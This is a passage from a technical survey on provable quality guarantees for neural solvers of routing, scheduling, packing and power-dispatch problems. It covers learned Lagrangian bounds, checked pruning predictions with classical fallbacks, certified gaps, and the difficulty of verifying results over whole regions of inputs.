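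The penalties are a case of *Lagrangian multipliers*, the weights that a relaxation puts on violations of the constraints it has dropped. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, study how much data a learner needs to choose these multipliers well, and name vehicle routing as one application. With *s* dropped constraints and *N* training instances, their upper bound on the error from using a finite sample scales as *s*¹·⁵/√*N*, and they prove that no method can do better than order *s*/√*N*. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many instances. This result covers new instances from the training distribution. On other instances, the relaxation's bound on the optimal value is still valid but may be too loose to use.

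In a Lagrangian relaxation, dropping more constraints makes the remaining problem faster to solve but can weaken the bound. *Bundle Network* (2025) notes that the Lagrangian bound can beat the linear relaxation bound only if the remaining problem is harder than a linear program.

Chen and colleagues use learned prices to find solutions rather than bounds. Their network adjusts the cost of each edge or node, and a separate procedure then looks for the cheapest solution of a simple, structured kind. In a path problem, for example, the structure is an ordering of the nodes, because finding the best path that respects an ordering is easy. They show that the excess cost over the optimum has two parts:

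$$\text{excess cost}=\Delta_{\text{cert}}+O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The structural part, Δ_cert, vanishes if the available structures and prices can represent an optimal solution. Otherwise, training the prices further will not remove it. The other part comes from imperfect optimisation and grows roughly in proportion to ε² when the predicted prices are wrong by a small amount ε. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern when assigning tasks to machines with limited capacity. The theory applies only near a well-behaved solution of the pricing problem, so it gives no guarantee against an attack that pushes the prices far off.

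The split helps a researcher decide whether to redesign the structure or train for longer, but it does not certify a solution's quality. Chen and colleagues use "certificate" to mean evidence that a solution is legal, and a legal solution shows only that the optimum is no higher than that solution's objective value. In the task-assignment test, the network shortlisted two machines per task, and a classical solver chose between them under a five-second limit. The researchers could calculate the average gap, 0.12%, because the benchmark's optimal values were already known.

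### Checked predictions and classical fallbacks

In Li and Hai's method, a network predicts which parts of an instance a solver can ignore, and a conventional program checks each prediction before it is used. Suppose a knapsack holds 10 kg and there are three 5 kg items worth 50, 45 and 20. Packing the first two gives a value of 95. If the network predicts that the third item can be ignored, the program calculates the most that a packing containing it could be worth, which is 20 + 50 = 70. This is less than 95, so no optimal packing contains the item and the program deletes it. If the network predicts that the second item can be ignored, the same calculation gives 45 + 50 = 95, so the program rejects the prediction.

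A similar test works for the TSP. If forcing an edge into the 1-tree raises the lower bound above the length of a known tour, no optimal tour uses that edge.

After the accepted deletions, a solver works on the smaller instance. If it finds nothing in time, a classical approximation algorithm solves the original instance. Suppose the deletions can raise the optimum by at most a factor ρ, the solver has a ratio of α_red on the smaller instance, and the fallback has a ratio of α. Then

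$$C\le\max(\rho\,\alpha_{\text{red}},\ \alpha)\cdot\mathrm{OPT},$$

whatever the network predicted. Li and Hai tested this by feeding the system false proposals at increasing rates. On Set Cover and on a related graph problem, the result was legal and within the bound in every trial.

However, the bound can be far too loose to be informative. For Set Cover, the method first solves a linear relaxation that gives each set a weight between 0 and 1, then deletes every set whose weight is below 1/*f*, where *f* is the largest number of sets that contain any one element. The weights of the sets containing any given element add up to at least 1, so at least one of those sets survives. The surviving sets therefore cover every element, and because each has a weight of at least 1/*f*, their total cost is at most *f* times the relaxation's value. The deletions thus raise the optimum by at most a factor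 of *f*.

On the benchmark rail507, which has 507 elements and 63,009 sets, *f* is 7,753. The method deleted 99.5% of the sets and found a solution with an objective value of 176, which is 1.15% above the optimum of 174. This took about 19 seconds, including solving the relaxation, compared with 530 seconds for the full instance. The guarantee allowed an objective value thousands of times higher. Comparing 176 with the value of the relaxation, which is a lower bound on the optimum, would have given a better certificate.

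Checking protected the solutions under distribution shift but sacrificed speed. Li and Hai trained a classifier to find knapsack items that appear in no optimal packing, then tested it on instances where value and weight were more closely related. Deleting every item the classifier named lost up to 26.2% of the optimal value. With the check, none of the 48 instances lost any value, but the program accepted only 3.8% of the proposed deletions on one kind of instance and none on the other. The answers stayed optimal because the classical solver solved nearly the whole problem itself. An attacker could therefore still slow the solver down, even without being able to worsen its answers.

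The clearest demonstration of a fallback comes from a different class of problem, power dispatch, in which a grid operator decides how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) cite earlier work in which networks for such problems had average gaps below 1% but worst cases above 100%. They trained one network to propose a dispatch and another to produce a valid lower bound. The system uses the proposal if the certified gap is within the operator's tolerance, and otherwise runs a classical solver.

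On the largest grid, with 240,000 demand scenarios, the combined system was over 1,000 times faster than the classical solver alone and guaranteed a gap of at most 2%. The classical solver took 711 seconds for all the scenarios. The networks took 0.64 seconds, and the combined system took about the same in total, so hardly any scenario can have needed the fallback. The scenarios were randomly sampled. If an attacker chose them, the 2% guarantee would still hold, but the speed advantage could disappear.

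Power dispatch is easier to certify than routing, scheduling or packing because it is a linear program. Computers can solve it exactly in polynomial time, and its best lower bound always equals the optimum. For an NP-hard problem, even the best bound from a relaxation may be below the optimum. If the bound is 3% below the optimum and the tolerance is 2%, every solution fails the test, including the optimal one, and the classical solver has to handle every instance. That solver may also run out of time before it finds a solution that passes.

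A similar TSP system could use POMO for tours, learned penalties for bounds and Concorde as the fallback, all of which already exist. No one appears to have published a test of this combination. It would add little at 100 cities, since Concorde quickly solves even adversarial instances of that size. It would be more useful for capacitated routing, where classical solvers are slower, but lower bounds there also tend to be weaker and take longer to compute.

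### Guarantees for every input in a region

For a minimization problem, a region guarantee needs an upper bound on the objective value of the solver's solution and a lower bound on the optimum, both valid for every permitted change to the instance. The optimum is easier to bound because small changes to the instance change it only slightly. If the lower bound for a 100-city map is 7.70 and one city may move by up to 0.01, the optimum is still at least 7.68. A proof that the solver's tour is no longer than 8.06 on every such map would guarantee a gap of at most 5%.

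Proving a limit on the length of the solver's tour is much harder. The usual method passes ranges through the network instead of single values. The ranges must be wide enough to include every real outcome, so they usually include impossible ones as well, and the excess grows with each layer. Wu and colleagues found that a single decision by the job scheduler Decima corresponds to a network of 140 layers, while most verification programs work well only on networks with fewer than 20.

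Working backwards from the outcome to be ruled out narrowed the ranges further. In a small example, the bad outcome would require one internal value to be at most −1.5, but the permitted inputs could only produce values between −0.1 and 1, so the bad outcome was impossible. On the 66 test cases with five jobs, adding this backward step raised the number settled within an hour from 26 to 49.

A constructive solver makes many such decisions, and each depends on the ones before it. With up to *K* choices at each of *R* steps, a verifier may have to examine *K*ᴿ sequences. Wu and colleagues considered at most a few scheduling decisions in a row. A 100-city tour from a fixed starting city involves 98 choices, since the last city is forced. Even if the ranges left only two possible cities at each step, there would be about 3 × 10²⁹ tours to examine.

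Decima also makes this work easier because its messages pass only between the stages of the same job. Wu and colleagues could therefore reuse their calculations for any job that had not changed since the last decision. In an attention-based routing solver, by contrast, every city's embedding depends on all the others, so moving one city can affect every choice in the tour.

The property they checked, strategy-proofness, is also simpler than solution quality, because checking it requires comparing scores but not knowing the best schedule. Each proof covered one starting situation and the permitted lies about it. A proof covering many starting situations at once would need a second copy of the network in the calculation, and Wu and colleagues left this for future work.

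Klamkin and colleagues object to using such verification to decide whether a network is fit for use, because it takes a lot of computation and because one very bad case in the region can rule out a network that does well on almost every instance it will be given. With a certificate for each answer, the operator can use the network and replace only its bad answers.

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues listed certified robustness as future work. No one appears to have published a guarantee yet on the solution quality of a neural routing, scheduling or packing solver that holds for every instance in a given region of inputs.

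A company can get a limited guarantee without analysing the network. Suppose it stores the tour of length 7.95 for its usual map, along with the lower bound of 7.70. If one city then moves by at most 0.01, the stored tour has length at most 7.97 and the optimum is at least 7.68. If the company always uses the shorter of the stored tour and the solver's new one, its gap is at most 3.8%, however long the new tour is. This limit rises to 8.7% if ten cities each move by up to 0.01, and to 75% if all 100 do.
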